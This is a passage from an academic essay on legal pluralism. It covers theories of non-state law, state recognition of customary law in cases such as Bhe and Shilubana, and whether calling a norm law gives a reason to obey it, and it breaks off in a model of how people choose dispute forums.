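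Woodman adds that state law has no sharp boundary either. He relies on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges draw on moral and political standards that no legislature or earlier court has laid down. If those standards are part of state law, lawyers cannot neatly separate state law from morality, and over-breadth is a problem for centralists as well as pluralists. A centralist can answer that a moral standard becomes law only when a court adopts it. That answer works better for settled rules than for new cases, where lawyers argue about what the law already requires before any court has ruled.

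Woodman gives up the idea of separate legal orders. If there are no bounded legal systems, only what he calls an "indiscriminate ocean of social norms", then nobody can count legal orders, every situation is plural to some degree, and the contrast between strong and weak pluralism becomes much less useful. Von Benda-Beckmann thinks this goes too far. People in West Sumatra treat Islamic law, state law and their own *adat* as distinct bodies of law, and a researcher can observe this even if the rules within each body are inconsistent.

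Von Benda-Beckmann also replies to Merry, arguing that the complaint about over-breadth confuses the question of whether law can exist without a state with the question of what makes any norm legal. A broad concept of law does not turn everything into law, and it does not make everything called law alike, because researchers can still describe the differences. This deals well with the fear that pluralists will treat a court and a village meeting as the same thing, but it does less to exclude the queue. He defines law partly by the claim that a norm is valid for a category of people or a territory, and someone who tells a stranger "we queue here" seems to be making such a claim.

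Roberts keeps the word "law" for the state because of the word's Western history. He also tested the best-known attempt to define the boundary, Teubner's code of legal and illegal, by asking how it differs from approval and disapproval, which are part of every norm. The difference might lie in the tone of command, the available sanctions, or the language of state lawyers. Roberts doubted that the code fitted societies without separate legal institutions, and asked whether anyone could find it in the talk of the Arusha of Tanzania. Even "you can't do that", said in a bus queue, could count as legal or as merely disapproving, and Teubner's code does not make clear which.

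Roberts recommends that researchers begin with the categories people use themselves, and then compare societies in terms that belong as little as possible to any one society. He concedes that nobody can do this perfectly. His approach avoids the boundary problem because he does not need to find where non-state law ends, but it leaves the definition of law to the state and its lawyers. If elders and a magistrate both hear witnesses and rule on who owns a field, Roberts can describe the resemblance in detail, but he cannot use the most obvious word, "law", for what they have in common.

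In *Rethinking the Rethinking of Legal Pluralism*, Shahar and Yefet (2023) argue that critics have expected the wrong things from legal pluralism. They consider it a research perspective, not a theory or an ideology, so it should not have to explain or predict anything. They let each researcher choose a definition of law to suit the topic, though they recommend broad ones. The perspective rests on four premises: plural legal orders exist everywhere, they shape one another, their relations involve power, and people choose among them.

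Their examples show that researchers can do good work without a general definition of law. In a study of water rights in the Andes, Boelens, Bustamante and De Vos found companies, governments, indigenous organisations and local groups fighting over water and over whether national, global or traditional rules should decide who got it. Keebet von Benda-Beckmann described how people in a village in West Sumatra "shopped" for the forum most likely to favour them. Merry, who discusses the same research, notes that the forums also competed for disputes, and that some people had far less choice than others. State courts, for example, refused to hear women's claims to rice plots because only the lineage's official representative could sue.

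The difficulty lies in the first premise. Shahar and Yefet call the plurality of legal orders an "omnipresent fact of life", an empirical claim whose truth depends on what counts as a legal order. If researchers may choose their own definitions, including broad ones, they are unlikely to find a society that refutes it. This freedom also makes their results harder to combine. One researcher may count only the court and the elders in the widow's village, while another adds her church, her savings club and the queue at the well. They would report very different amounts of legal pluralism in the same place, and Shahar and Yefet give no way to decide between the two counts.

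## What state recognition does to non-state law

When a state court enforces a custom, it may turn a social practice into law, change a law that people already had, or simply report that this law exists. Griffiths thought researchers could learn little about the rules people live by from a state's permission. Ralf Michaels, by contrast, thinks that a legal order is law only in relation to another legal order that recognises it.

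These effects can occur together. A judge who means only to report a custom may change it by writing it down. South African courts have struggled with this problem for decades.

### Official and living customary law

Official customary law is the version of a custom found in statutes, court decisions and textbooks. Living customary law is the set of rules a community follows now. Justice Sandile Ngcobo added a third version, the one academics teach, in his dissent in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004). He wrote that all three differ and that this makes the true custom hard to identify.

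The official version often took shape under colonial rule. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the legal historian Martin Chanock studied the colonial courts of what are now Malawi and Zambia. Young men were leaving the villages for wage work, and chiefs and older men were losing control over them and over women. British officials wanted stable villages and chiefs they could govern through. Chanock argued that officials readily accepted strict rules on marriage and adultery that chiefs described as ancient, and that the courts enforced these rules as custom. Woodman cites his work as part of a literature on the "invention" of customary law in Africa.

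The majority in *Bhe* quotes the legal scholar Nhlapo, who argues that colonial rule in South Africa exaggerated a patriarchal bias that African custom had always had, so "invention" may be too strong a word for what happened there. For example, colonial law treated women as permanent minors. Before that, everyone under a household head had been a minor, including unmarried sons and married sons who had not yet set up their own homes. Officials also treated the male head as the only person who could hold property, and ignored wives' strong rights to use land. Wives lost the protection of custom and did not gain the protection of formal law.

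Translation added to the distortion. Ngcobo distinguishes succession to a dead man's position from inheritance of his property, and quotes Chuma Himonga, a scholar of African law, on Zambia, where the successor may administer the estate and take a larger share, but a much wider group of relatives has a right to inherit. An English-speaking official who asked for the "heir" could receive a correct answer and still misunderstand who would inherit the property.

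### A house in Khayelitsha

The main applicants in *Bhe* were two young sisters. Their father, Vuyo Mgolombane, was a carpenter. From 1990 he lived with their mother, a domestic worker, in a temporary shelter in Khayelitsha, Cape Town. He used state housing subsidies to buy the property and some building materials, but died without a will in 2002, before he could build a house. Under the rule of male primogeniture, a man's eldest son succeeds him, and if he has no male descendants, his father does. A magistrate therefore named Mgolombane's father as sole heir. The girls' grandfather lived far away in the Eastern Cape and planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

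The judges heard a second case together with the first. Charlotte Shibi's unmarried brother died in 1995, and the magistrate appointed a male cousin to manage the estate. Relatives, including the cousin's mother, complained that he was misusing the money. A lawyer took over and awarded the remaining 11,468 rand to another male cousin. Shibi received nothing because she was a woman.

The magistrates applied the custom because section 23 of the Black Administration Act of 1927 required it for many Africans who died without a will. Regulations under the section exempted some Africans, whose property passed as if they had been "a European". The Constitutional Court of South Africa unanimously struck down section 23 as racist. The judges considered the argument that the section at least recognised customary law in a plural society, but found that its effect had been to "ossify" that law.

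The majority then examined the custom itself. In its older setting, an heir took the dead man's place as head of the family, controlling its property but also supporting everyone who had depended on him. In modern towns, the heir often lived elsewhere and simply took the property. The dead man's relatives might still have a claim to support, but most were too poor to enforce it. A court could therefore copy the old rule accurately and still change its effect, because the heir could get an order for the house much more easily than the dead man's children could get one for their support.

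People had meanwhile been changing the rule themselves. South Africa's Law Reform Commission reported that in some places the youngest son was replacing the eldest as heir. Widows often took over their husbands' land, especially when they had young children. But the commission also found that relatives often evicted widows or merely tolerated them. A judge therefore could not assume that replacing official customary law with living customary law would protect women.

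The majority declared male primogeniture invalid so far as it kept women and children born outside marriage from inheriting property. It did not write the living law into its order because it had too little evidence of what that law was. It also declined to leave the task to later cases, since change would be slow and magistrates would probably keep following the official rule. Until parliament acted, the ordinary statute on intestate succession would apply, with changes for men who had several wives. If a man left two wives and four children, for example, a child's share would be a sixth of the estate, and each wife would receive that share or a minimum set by the minister, whichever was larger.

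Ngcobo would have kept the custom and developed it so that women could be successors too. Both customary law and the statute would have remained available, subject to fairness and the interests of children and other dependants. He pointed out that nobody in the case had tried to establish the living law. The majority had invited the National House of Traditional Leaders to comment, but the House sent no submission.

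Van Niekerk, a law professor at the University of South Africa, predicted that abolishing such a central rule would be a "theoretical exercise" and would deepen the gap between living and official law. This underestimates the judgment's effect in cases like the sisters'. The order required their grandfather to sign the documents transferring the estate to them, and he could not keep the property by appealing to custom. But van Niekerk may be right about land that a family holds without a title deed, where relatives and neighbours decide who can stay.

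The majority left some room for living law by allowing families to agree on a different division of an estate. Two widows might agree that one would take all the land, provided the children did not lose by it. Officials would have to check that stronger relatives had not forced the agreement on weaker ones. This is hard to check in practice, because a widow who needs her brothers-in-law's help may tell an official that she agreed freely even if she did not.

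Parliament later passed its own reform of customary succession. Himonga (2017), in *Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha*, compares Ngcobo's dissent with recent fieldwork and finds that it agrees with living customary law in major areas. She hopes this will guide courts in interpreting the new act. If she is right, the dissent was closer to actual practice than the official rule the magistrates had applied. This does not show that the majority should have followed the dissent, because the judges did not have her evidence in 2004.

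### A community changes its rule on chiefs

The judges in *Bhe* expressly left open whether male primogeniture could still govern traditional leadership. Four years later, they faced that question in a case from the Valoyi community in Limpopo province, where the chief is called the *hosi*. As Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) recounts, Ms Shilubana's father, Hosi Fofoza Nwamitwa, died in 1968. She was his eldest child, but the custom of the time did not allow a woman to succeed him. He had no son, so his brother Richard became *hosi*.

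In December 1996, the royal family decided to end male primogeniture and make Shilubana the next chief. The family wanted to bring the custom into line with the constitutional right to equality, according to the Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* (2008). Richard died in 2001, and his eldest son claimed the position under the old rule. Two courts ruled for him. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that Shilubana's appointment did not follow Valoyi customs and traditions.

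The evidence supported the lower courts, because the chieftaincy had followed male primogeniture for five generations. But a test based only on past practice makes it almost impossible for a community to change its custom lawfully, since the first woman to become chief will always depart from that practice. In June 2008, the Constitutional Court ruled for Shilubana. It held that judges should consider a community's traditions but must also look at its present practice and respect its right to develop its own law. They should weigh this right against the need for certainty and the rights of the people concerned. Ngcobo, who had dissented in *Bhe*, joined the unanimous judgment.

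The judges in *Shilubana*, unlike those in *Bhe*, had a decision with a known date, made by people who claimed authority to change the rule. In Hart's terms, the Valoyi had a secondary rule that allowed them to replace a primary one. Hart thought that customary orders lacked fully developed rules of this kind, so the case is evidence against him, at least for this community in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence of how the Valoyi changed their customs before colonial rule.

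When the Court accepted the royal family's decision, it also accepted the family's authority to speak for the Valoyi, some of whom supported the son. The family had itself acted partly because of the state's constitution. The result protected a woman in this case, but the same respect for traditional leaders could help them impose a rule that most of their people reject. Colonial officials also relied on leaders to tell them what the custom was, but unlike the Court, they had no constitution to test the answer against.

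Nwauche (2009), in *Distinction Without Difference*, thinks the judgment shows a more sympathetic understanding of customary law, but criticises it for treating customary law as something only black South Africans have. The constitution protects other groups' practices through rights to culture, language and religion. Nwauche thinks this distinction is wrong and makes no significant difference. A community's rule on who may lead it can serve a similar purpose whether lawyers call it customary law or a cultural practice.

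### Whether strong and weak pluralism can be kept apart

Griffiths would have called the system under section 23 weak pluralism, because a statute set out when magistrates should apply custom. In his view, such a statute adds variety to one legal order without creating a second. He saw this kind of pluralism as a matter of legal doctrine, not a fact about how people behave.

*Bhe* supports Woodman's view that state law is a social fact too, so a statement of its rules can accurately describe part of social life. Section 23 was legal doctrine, but two children nearly lost their home because of it. Woodman also thinks the sharp line helps the centralists whom Griffiths opposed, because it makes state law seem fundamentally different from every other kind.

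Shahar, who objects to Griffiths's picture of a unified state, thinks Griffiths also assumed that a custom loses its separate effect on people's lives once the state recognises it. But litigants may argue over whether the state should recognise a custom. Shahar discusses Nurit Tsafrir's research on the *sulha*, a customary agreement to settle disputes peacefully, in Israeli criminal courts. A *sulha* made outside court often improves a defendant's chance of avoiding prison, but occasionally a judge treats it as a sign of guilt. Shahar infers that a defendant might want the court to consider the agreement in one case and ignore it in another.

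He also argues that state law can override rules within orders that Griffiths classed as separate from it. Griffiths counted a university's internal rules as part of strong pluralism, but a court in a liberal state would probably strike down a university rule excluding women. The university's legal order is only semi-autonomous, as Moore's term implies.

The South African cases show that a custom can fall on both sides of Griffiths's distinction. The Valoyi rule on chiefs came from the royal family, but state judges also enforced it. Griffiths could answer that there were two rules with the same content, one in the Valoyi legal order and one in the state's. That answer is coherent, and it helps explain how the rules could differ before 2008, when the lower courts still followed the old one. But the two rules were closely connected. The state's constitution helped persuade the royal family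 to change its rule, and the Court then changed the state's rule to match.

*Bhe* also shows why researchers should keep some version of the distinction. Magistrates were enforcing one form of male primogeniture while many families followed another or ignored the rule. A researcher who treated these as a single custom would miss the problem that divided the judges. Griffiths's warning against reading social behaviour from legal texts is still sound, even though the texts have effects of their own. Asking who can change each rule and who enforces it is more useful than sorting whole customs into strong and weak pluralism.

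Shahar would keep the two labels but define them by how much choice litigants have. Pluralism is strong if a person can take the same dispute to more than one forum, and weak if the system assigns each group to its own forum. His example is a reform in Israel, where Muslims had to take almost all family disputes to sharia courts, while Jews, Christians and Druze could take many of theirs to civil courts. After women's and civil rights groups had campaigned for more than six years, the state extended the reach of its civil courts in 2001, and a Muslim woman who has separated from her husband can now claim maintenance in either a sharia or a civil court.

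Shahar's measure is a good way to gauge what pluralism offers a litigant, but it does not answer Griffiths's question. Two state courts could give her a choice even if no law existed outside the state. A village where elders and state judges both hear land disputes could have strong pluralism in Griffiths's sense but very little in Shahar's, if a widow there cannot afford the journey to court. Researchers could use both measures under different names.

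### Michaels's relational theory

Michaels (2017), in *Law and Recognition*, gives recognition a larger role in his theory of law for a world of overlapping laws. He thinks most theories start with a single legal system and add the others as an afterthought. Hart explained how a system's own officials recognise its law. Michaels adds external recognition, by which "law is law insofar as it is recognized externally by other legal systems".

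Michaels calls the rules by which one legal order recognises another "tertiary rules", because they add to Hart's primary and secondary rules. A familiar example is the rule that determines when an English judge applies French law to a contract. A village might similarly have a rule that its elders will respect the marriages of a neighbouring people. In *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, Tamanaha quotes Michaels's claim that such rules are a necessary element of legal systems. Michaels compares legal orders to states, which need recognition from other states to have full standing in international law.

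On Michaels's theory, whether something is law depends on which other legal order it is considered in relation to. Village custom may be law in relation to the neighbouring people's law but not in relation to the state's. Michaels applies the same requirement to state law, so he does not openly favour the state. His theory also explains a common situation that receives less attention in Hart's. A couple who marry in one country and separate in another need to know how each country's law treats the other's.

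Tamanaha finds a gap in the reasoning. Suppose a village has tertiary rules and recognises the state's law, but the state does not recognise the village's. The village's order is then not law in relation to the state. If the village has no such rules but the state recognises its order anyway, the order is law in relation to the state. So a legal order's own tertiary rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for it to be law in relation to another order, which depends instead on whether the other order recognises it.

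The objection succeeds against the claim that every legal order must have tertiary rules. A weaker version of the theory remains possible, because an order that recognises another still needs a rule for doing so. Michaels also says that a system is not "complete" without tertiary rules under conditions of legal pluralism. An incomplete legal system may still be a legal system. In this weaker form, the theory describes what legal orders need in order to deal with one another, and Tamanaha's examples do little to undermine it.

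Requiring recognition also creates a regress. If an order is law only when another legal order recognises it, that second order needs recognition too, and so on without end. Tamanaha reports that Michaels acknowledges this regress but thinks every theory of law faces it. Tamanaha disagrees, because he relies on what people in a community recognise as law, and those people do not need another community's approval first. Michaels could also reply that two orders become law for each other at the same time, just as two people can become business partners without either being a partner first. That would stop the regress for neighbours who recognise each other, but on the strong version of the theory, a community that had no contact with any other still could not have law.

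### Courts that found law already there

Tamanaha tests the theory on the British colonisation of Australia. The British treated the country as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, and denied that its people had any law. Settlers and the government could then take the land without regard to existing property rights. In *Mabo v Queensland* (1992), a case brought by people from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, Australia's High Court accepted that indigenous customary law had given people rights in land before the British arrived.

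Tamanaha argues that, on the strong version of Michaels's theory, this customary law became law only when the Australian legal system recognised it. But the judges asked whether it had existed beforehand, and they gave its earlier existence as a reason for their decision. Their question would make no sense if their decision had created the law.

Michaels could answer in part that the islanders' law had always been law for any neighbouring people who respected it, and that *Mabo* changed only its relation to Australian law. Courts can also backdate the effects of a decision, as the South African judges did when they applied *Bhe* to deaths since April 1994. But the High Court recognised the islanders' rights because it found that they had held them under their own law, rather than simply choosing an earlier date. A theory of recognition should be able to explain the court's reason.

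In New Zealand, the state granted recognition and later withdrew it. Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with powerful Māori chiefs in 1840, and statutes of 1865 and 1873 recognised Māori customary property rights. In *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice Prendergast called the treaty a "simple nullity" because, in his view, the Māori had no form of law. He held that the statutes could not bring a non-existent body of law into being. Tamanaha points out the irony that, under Michaels's theory, a statute could create law in this way, and a judge or legislature could later make the same law disappear.

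Prendergast's ruling affected how New Zealand courts treated Māori claims to land, so the loss of recognition was real, but it did not stop Māori from living by their own rules. Michaels's theory describes the loss of recognition well if it means only that Māori law had lost its standing in the state's courts. The Chief Justice's view that Māori had no law is little evidence of how Māori families divided their land in 1880.

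New Zealand's Supreme Court took a very different view in *Ellis v R* (2022). Peter Ellis, who was not Māori, had died while appealing against his criminal convictions, and the Court had to decide whether the appeal could continue. Experts on *tikanga*, the Māori body of law and custom, gave evidence that, among other things, a person's standing still matters after death. All the judges agreed that *tikanga* can help shape the common law where relevant. Judges in the majority described *tikanga* as the country's first law and declined to apply colonial-era tests for which customs the common law could take in.

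Calling *tikanga* the "first law" implies that it was law before any British court accepted it. But once judges use *tikanga* to develop the common law, they have to say what it requires, and other courts may rely on their description. South African experience suggests that a written version of customary law can gradually replace the living one in court. New Zealand judges can reduce this risk by continuing to hear from Māori experts instead of only citing earlier judgments.

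### Rabbinical courts and Islamic marriages

A rabbinical court, or *beth din*, decides disputes under Jewish law. In the United States, people who want a *beth din* to settle a business dispute can agree in writing to accept its decision. A state court may then enforce that decision as the result of private arbitration. Tamanaha quotes the rules of the Beth Din of America, under which cases are decided by Jewish law. The people who use the *beth din* therefore see two legal systems at work, while the state treats their agreement as a contract and applies its own arbitration law. Jewish law itself recognises the law of the state.

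This case is awkward for Michaels. If enforcing the award counted as recognition, Jewish law would be law in relation to American law. Tamanaha says it does not count, because the court would enforce an award based on the parties' own private rules in the same way. He seems right about what the court is doing, but an observer who looked only at the outcome could easily miss this, since the loser has to pay whether or not the court is recognizing Jewish law. Anyone who makes law depend on recognition has to specify whether the state must accept the norms, the tribunal or only the result.

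Some religious authorities do not want state recognition. Tamanaha reports that several sharia councils in Britain were reluctant to seek formal status as arbitrators, which they considered "un-Islamic". He also quotes a 2017 fatwa by the Islamic Council of Europe. It holds that a civil divorce granted at a wife's request does not end her Islamic marriage, so she cannot marry another man until a body that Muslims accept has dissolved it.

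English courts can be just as unwilling to recognise an Islamic marriage. In *Attorney General v Akhter* (2020), a couple had held a *nikah*, an Islamic marriage ceremony, in a London restaurant in 1998. They never had a civil wedding, although the woman wanted one. When they separated, she asked the court to declare the marriage void, which would have allowed her to seek a share of the man's property. The Court of Appeal refused, holding that the event was a "non-qualifying ceremony" that had not created even a void marriage in English law.

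Tamanaha uses the ruling to show that each order can refuse to recognize what the other has done. An English court may treat a woman as single although she married in her mosque, and her community may still consider her married after a court has divorced her. He cites research finding that more than half of Muslim marriages in Britain have no civil registration. On Michaels's theory, he argues, neither order is law in relation to the other. Yet both orders have serious consequences for the woman, and Tamanaha thinks a theory that excludes such an obvious case of legal pluralism must be wrong.

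The conflict is narrower than his account suggests. English courts generally recognise a *nikah* performed abroad if it was valid under the law of the country where it took place. The same ceremony may therefore create a marriage in English law if held in Lahore but not in a London restaurant. When the ceremony takes place in Lahore, the English judge is recognising Pakistan's law, which gives effect to the Islamic ceremony. This supports Tamanaha's view that Michaels's theory fits relations between states much better than relations between a state and a religion.

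A Muslim couple in England can avoid the problem by also having a civil wedding, or by marrying in a mosque registered for weddings and following the legal formalities. In 2022, the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, proposed regulating the person who conducts a wedding instead of the building. An authorised imam could then conduct a legally binding *nikah* in a restaurant or a family home, and more wives could claim property in an English court if they separated. But the state would recognise the wedding, not the Islamic law of marriage, so a woman with a civil divorce might still need a religious one before her community accepted that she was free to remarry.

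## Whether calling a norm law gives a reason to obey it

A Muslim woman in England who has a civil divorce but no religious one may know exactly what English law and her community's law each allow and still not know whether she should remarry. If a rule is law, certain people identify, apply or enforce it. To conclude that she should follow the rule, she also needs a reason why people in her position should do what this law requires.

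Calling a norm law does not by itself give a reason to obey it, even when the norm comes from the state. John Austin, who explained law as a sovereign's commands, wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another". Some natural law theorists define law so that a sufficiently unjust rule does not count as law at all. But then someone has to show that a rule is not too unjust before calling it law, so the moral argument is still needed, only at an earlier stage.

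Penalties for breaking a norm do not create an obligation to obey it either. Hart distinguished being obliged to hand one's purse to a gunman from having an obligation to do so. A widow whose neighbours will stop helping her if she keeps her fields has a strong practical reason to give them up, but she would have much the same reason if her brothers-in-law were simply stronger than she was. Griffiths wanted sociologists to find out when people follow rules, which is a question about causes. He treated judging a law morally, for example by utilitarian standards, as a separate exercise.

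### Candidates for the missing premise

Three examples from outside the state can help test whether calling a norm law gives a reason to obey it. A church requires members to take disputes with each other to its elders before going to court. A village custom gives a dead man's fields to his brothers. A company's house rules require workers to switch off machines before cleaning them and forbid them to take second jobs.

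People can bind themselves by consent. An adult who joins a church knowing its rules has agreed to take her quarrels to its elders, while someone baptised as a baby has not. Workers who sign a contract have a reason to follow their employer's rules as they stood that day. The reason is weaker if management adds a ban on second jobs a year later, or if there is no other employer nearby.

The widow probably never agreed to the inheritance custom, though someone might say that she accepted it by marrying into the village and staying there. David Hume rejected a similar argument about governments in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying there when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection applies to the inheritance statute as much as to the custom, because the widow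 never agreed to obey parliament either.

Membership may create duties without consent, as it seems to in families. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin argued that a group's practices create such duties only if they can be seen as showing equal concern for all its members. He considered a culture in which parents choose husbands for their daughters but not wives for their sons. He thought a daughter there might have some duty to defer if people sincerely believe that daughters matter as much as sons and need this protection, though the injustice of the practice could override that duty. In his view, she has no such duty if they think daughters matter less.

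By this test, a custom that gives the brothers the fields might bind the widow if it also requires them to support her, but not if it leaves her destitute. The church's rule might pass if the elders take everyone's complaints equally seriously. The company's rules are harder to defend this way, since most people treat a job as a bargain and do not expect an employer to care about them as a family would.

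Fair procedure can give people a reason to accept a decision they think is wrong. The elders of the church and the village may listen carefully to both sides, but a woman has less reason to accept their ruling if women have no say in choosing them. Workers have more reason to follow house rules that their union negotiated than rules management wrote alone. Similarly, the widow has more reason to accept the inheritance statute if she could vote for the parliament that passed it. Still, a fair procedure cannot justify every result, since nobody should lose her home on a coin toss, even though a coin toss is fair.

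The case for obeying the custom is stronger if other people have relied on it. The husband may have inherited the fields under the same rule, ahead of his sisters, and his brothers may have fed the household in bad years because they expected the land to stay in the family. Hart argued in a 1955 article that people who have restricted their own freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefited. Workers who clean machines rely on their colleagues to leave the machines off. A church member who kept a quarrel out of court may expect the same of others.

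Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot create a duty simply by giving someone benefits. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. You have enjoyed listening, but Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. The widow's case is less clear, because her household may have asked for the brothers' help. Even if it did, she might owe them repayment rather than the whole farm.

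### Raz on legitimate authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gave an account of when people should treat someone's orders as binding, using the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute. The arbitrator should decide by weighing the reasons that already apply to them, such as what they agreed and who broke the agreement. Once he has decided, they should act on his decision and not on their own view of those reasons, because otherwise there was little point in asking him.

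Raz generalised from this example that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs, and that the directives should then replace those reasons in their deliberations. According to his "normal justification thesis", someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following his directives than by relying on your own judgement. He later added that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

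On this account, authority varies by person and by subject. Raz suggested that a villager who had lived beside a river all his life might not be subject to the government's authority over navigation and conservation on the river, because he could know it better than officials did. Raz thought that every legal system claims legitimate authority but may lack it, and he denied any general obligation to obey the law, even in a reasonably just state.

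The company's safety rule easily passes Raz's test if the engineer who wrote it knows more about the machines than the workers do. The ban on second jobs may fail, because it mainly reflects the company's interests rather than the reasons that apply to a worker with children to feed. The church elders may settle a quarrel between two angry members better than the members could. They have much less claim to obedience from a woman whose husband beats her, if their main aim is to keep the marriage together. A believer may also follow the elders because she thinks they know God's will, but their authority then depends on whether they do.

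The village elders may well have authority over the boundaries between families' land, since they remember who planted which trees. This does not give them authority over whether widows should inherit, especially if the elders are men who stand to gain from the custom. A distant judge who knows nothing about the boundaries may be more reliable on inheritance. Raz's account therefore allows the widow to accept the elders' word on the boundaries and the court's on whether she should inherit.

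The account largely leaves open who has a right to decide. In principle, a very wise outsider could gain authority over the village even if nobody there chose him. Raz's added condition partly meets this objection, because people may have good reason to run some of their own affairs even if an outsider would run them better. But the condition does not specify which affairs, so fair procedure still matters.

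None of these premises depends on calling the rule "law". A defender of state law could reply that people need final decisions and so should support the institution that provides them. This is a good reason to obey a fair court whose rulings end disputes. But in a remote village the institution that ends disputes may be the council of elders, so the argument does not always support obeying the state.

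### Deferring to other legal orders

A state may have good reason to let a village decide its own land cases even if a particular widow has no duty to accept the result. People who have managed their land for generations have a claim to keep governing themselves, especially where a colonial power imported the alternative. But *Customary Legal Empowerment in Namibia and Ghana?* describes customary law as unwritten and negotiable, and notes that some people have more power than others to define it. It recommends including vulnerable people in the forums where customary law is defined. A state could make this a condition of deferring to the village, for example by requiring that women sit among the elders who hear land cases.

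Another argument for deference is that customary forums are easier to reach. According to IDLO's *Women's Participation and Leadership in Customary and Informal Justice Systems* (2023), most people worldwide who seek justice use customary or informal systems, and women are the largest group of users. High costs, inaccessible courts and unfamiliar languages often keep women out of the formal system. But people may use a forum they don't approve of because they have no alternative. Lakew, Birhanu and Ganta (2026) find that *shimglina*, a customary way of settling disputes in Ethiopia, gives rural women an accessible forum for land disputes but often reproduces gender inequality. Abolishing it would not make formal courts easier for these women to reach.

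Elders also know the land and the families, but that knowledge may come with loyalties and grudges, so it doesn't make them impartial. A state could accept their findings of fact and still let a judge review the rule they applied, much as the Court of Justice of the European Union left the facts to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in *Seraing*.

The main argument against deference is that it can strengthen people who already have power. *A Democracy-Friendly Theory of the Rule of Law* argues that custom tends to be conservative and benefits some people more than others. Santos also warns that non-state law can be despotic. But *A Democracy-Friendly Theory* criticises courts too, for favouring property owners and people who can afford to sue, and for treating campaigns for women's equality as disorder. A legislator should therefore compare the elders with the court that would hear the widow's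 case, rather than with an ideal court.

Defenders of group autonomy often reply that people who dislike a group's rules can leave. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that women and girls are often the least able to leave the groups that treat them worst. *Using the Law to Change the Custom* (Aldashev, Chaara and colleagues, 2010) describes women in the Senegal river valley who knew that the Qur'an gave a daughter half a son's share of an inheritance, but did not challenge the custom that gave her none. A woman whose marriage ended could traditionally return to her father's land and farm there, but she risked losing this protection if she antagonised her male relatives.

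A woman may not have to leave the community to escape one of its rulings. *Women seeking justice*, on the lower courts of Benin, reports that women can and do go to formal courts if they feel that family, religious or customary forums have served them badly. This option protects women, but one who sues her relatives may still lose their support.

Deference can do the most harm in matters of women's property. Aldashev and colleagues cite research in two areas of Uganda in which 29 percent of 204 widows said people had taken property from them after their husbands died. In Zambia, 41 percent of female-headed households with orphans reported losing all their cattle.

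Custom may not be the only cause of these losses. As land became scarce in parts of Africa, relatives increasingly disputed women's customary rights to use it, so some widows lost protection that custom had once given them. A right to inherit does not always protect women either. In the city of Maradi in Niger, half of the women who had inherited land from their fathers lost it because their brothers sold or took it. Replacing a custom with a statute will do little for such women unless someone enforces the statute.

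The case for deference is therefore strongest where members have a say in the rules and can take a dispute elsewhere without losing the support they depend on, and weakest for a widow who can do neither.

### Why people choose one forum over another

In *Delivering Justice to the Poor* (2013), the economists Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi studied more than 4,500 disputes in rural Liberia. People often preferred customary forums, which were cheaper and tried to repair the harm, whereas state courts tended to punish. But plaintiffs disadvantaged by custom, such as women with complaints against men, were more likely to turn to the state.

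Sandefur and Siddiqi also ran a randomised trial in which community paralegals trained in state law offered people free mediation and advocacy. People who received the offer had better results in their disputes and more secure household food supplies. The paralegals applied state law through a style of mediation that villagers already used, so poor people could benefit from state law without going to court.

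In *Customary Courts, State Institutions, or Opting Out*, Funjika and Honig (2025) analysed 5,264 disputes that 4,216 households in Zambia, Malawi and Kenya reported in a 2019 survey. People took 35 percent of the disputes to customary forums, 15 percent to state forums and 7 percent to neighbours or others without an official position. They sought no help in 42 percent.

Funjika and Honig then measured how much people's choice of forum varied within each village, on an index where 0 means everyone who sought help used the same one. Their model predicts that people in a village at 0 would seek no help in 44 percent of disputes, compared with 28 percent in a village at 0.6. Customary forums therefore seem to add to the help available instead of merely replacing the state's. But this is a correlation, and the analysis included only two Kenyan villages.

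Status affected who sought help and where. Relatives of a customary leader were more likely to use customary forums, and people with secondary education were more likely to use state forums. Married women had a predicted 53 percent chance of seeking help from any forum, compared with 62 percent for married men. Women who sought help were no more likely than men to prefer one type of forum to the other. Having more forums may therefore help a village as a whole but leave many women without help.

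In *Formalizing Dispute Resolution*, Mattsson and Mobarak (2025) tested the effect of adding village courts in a large field experiment in rural Bangladesh. The courts had state-backed powers but were meant to keep some of the advantages of informal justice. They more than doubled the share of disputes resolved in state-sanctioned courts, but the *shalish*, an informal village institution, remained dominant. The experiment found no effect on congestion in higher courts or on economic activity. State backing alone did not outweigh people's reasons for continuing to use the *shalish*.

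How an adjudicator treats the weaker party can matter as much as who appointed him. Researchers in Zambia surveyed 2,216 small manufacturers, about 60 percent of those eligible, and had entrepreneurs and market chiefs play trust games (International Growth Centre, 2026). Players could invest in each other's businesses under different rules for settling disputes. In one version, the market chief did not know the gender of the person bringing the dispute. *Why trust matters* (Ashraf, Delfino and colleagues, 2025) reports that women trusted others as much as men did once they had access to adjudicators who protected the weak. Both men and women then did business more efficiently. The games concerned business partnerships, so the effect may be smaller in a family quarrel over land.

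### How a statute can change a custom

A statute may help people who never go to court. Aldashev and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this could happen. In their model, the customary judge, who may be a council of elders, has a verdict he prefers but also wants people to keep bringing him their disputes. A poor person who dislikes his verdict can go to a state court, but the outcome is uncertain and she loses the benefits of community life. In simplified form, she stays with the custom if

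Y + δu(custom) ≥ ω + δ[u(court) − c].

Y is the value she gets from belonging to the community, and ω is what she could have outside it. The two u terms are the value she expects from the customary verdict and from the court's. The term c is the cost of going to court, and δ is the weight of disputes in her overall welfare.

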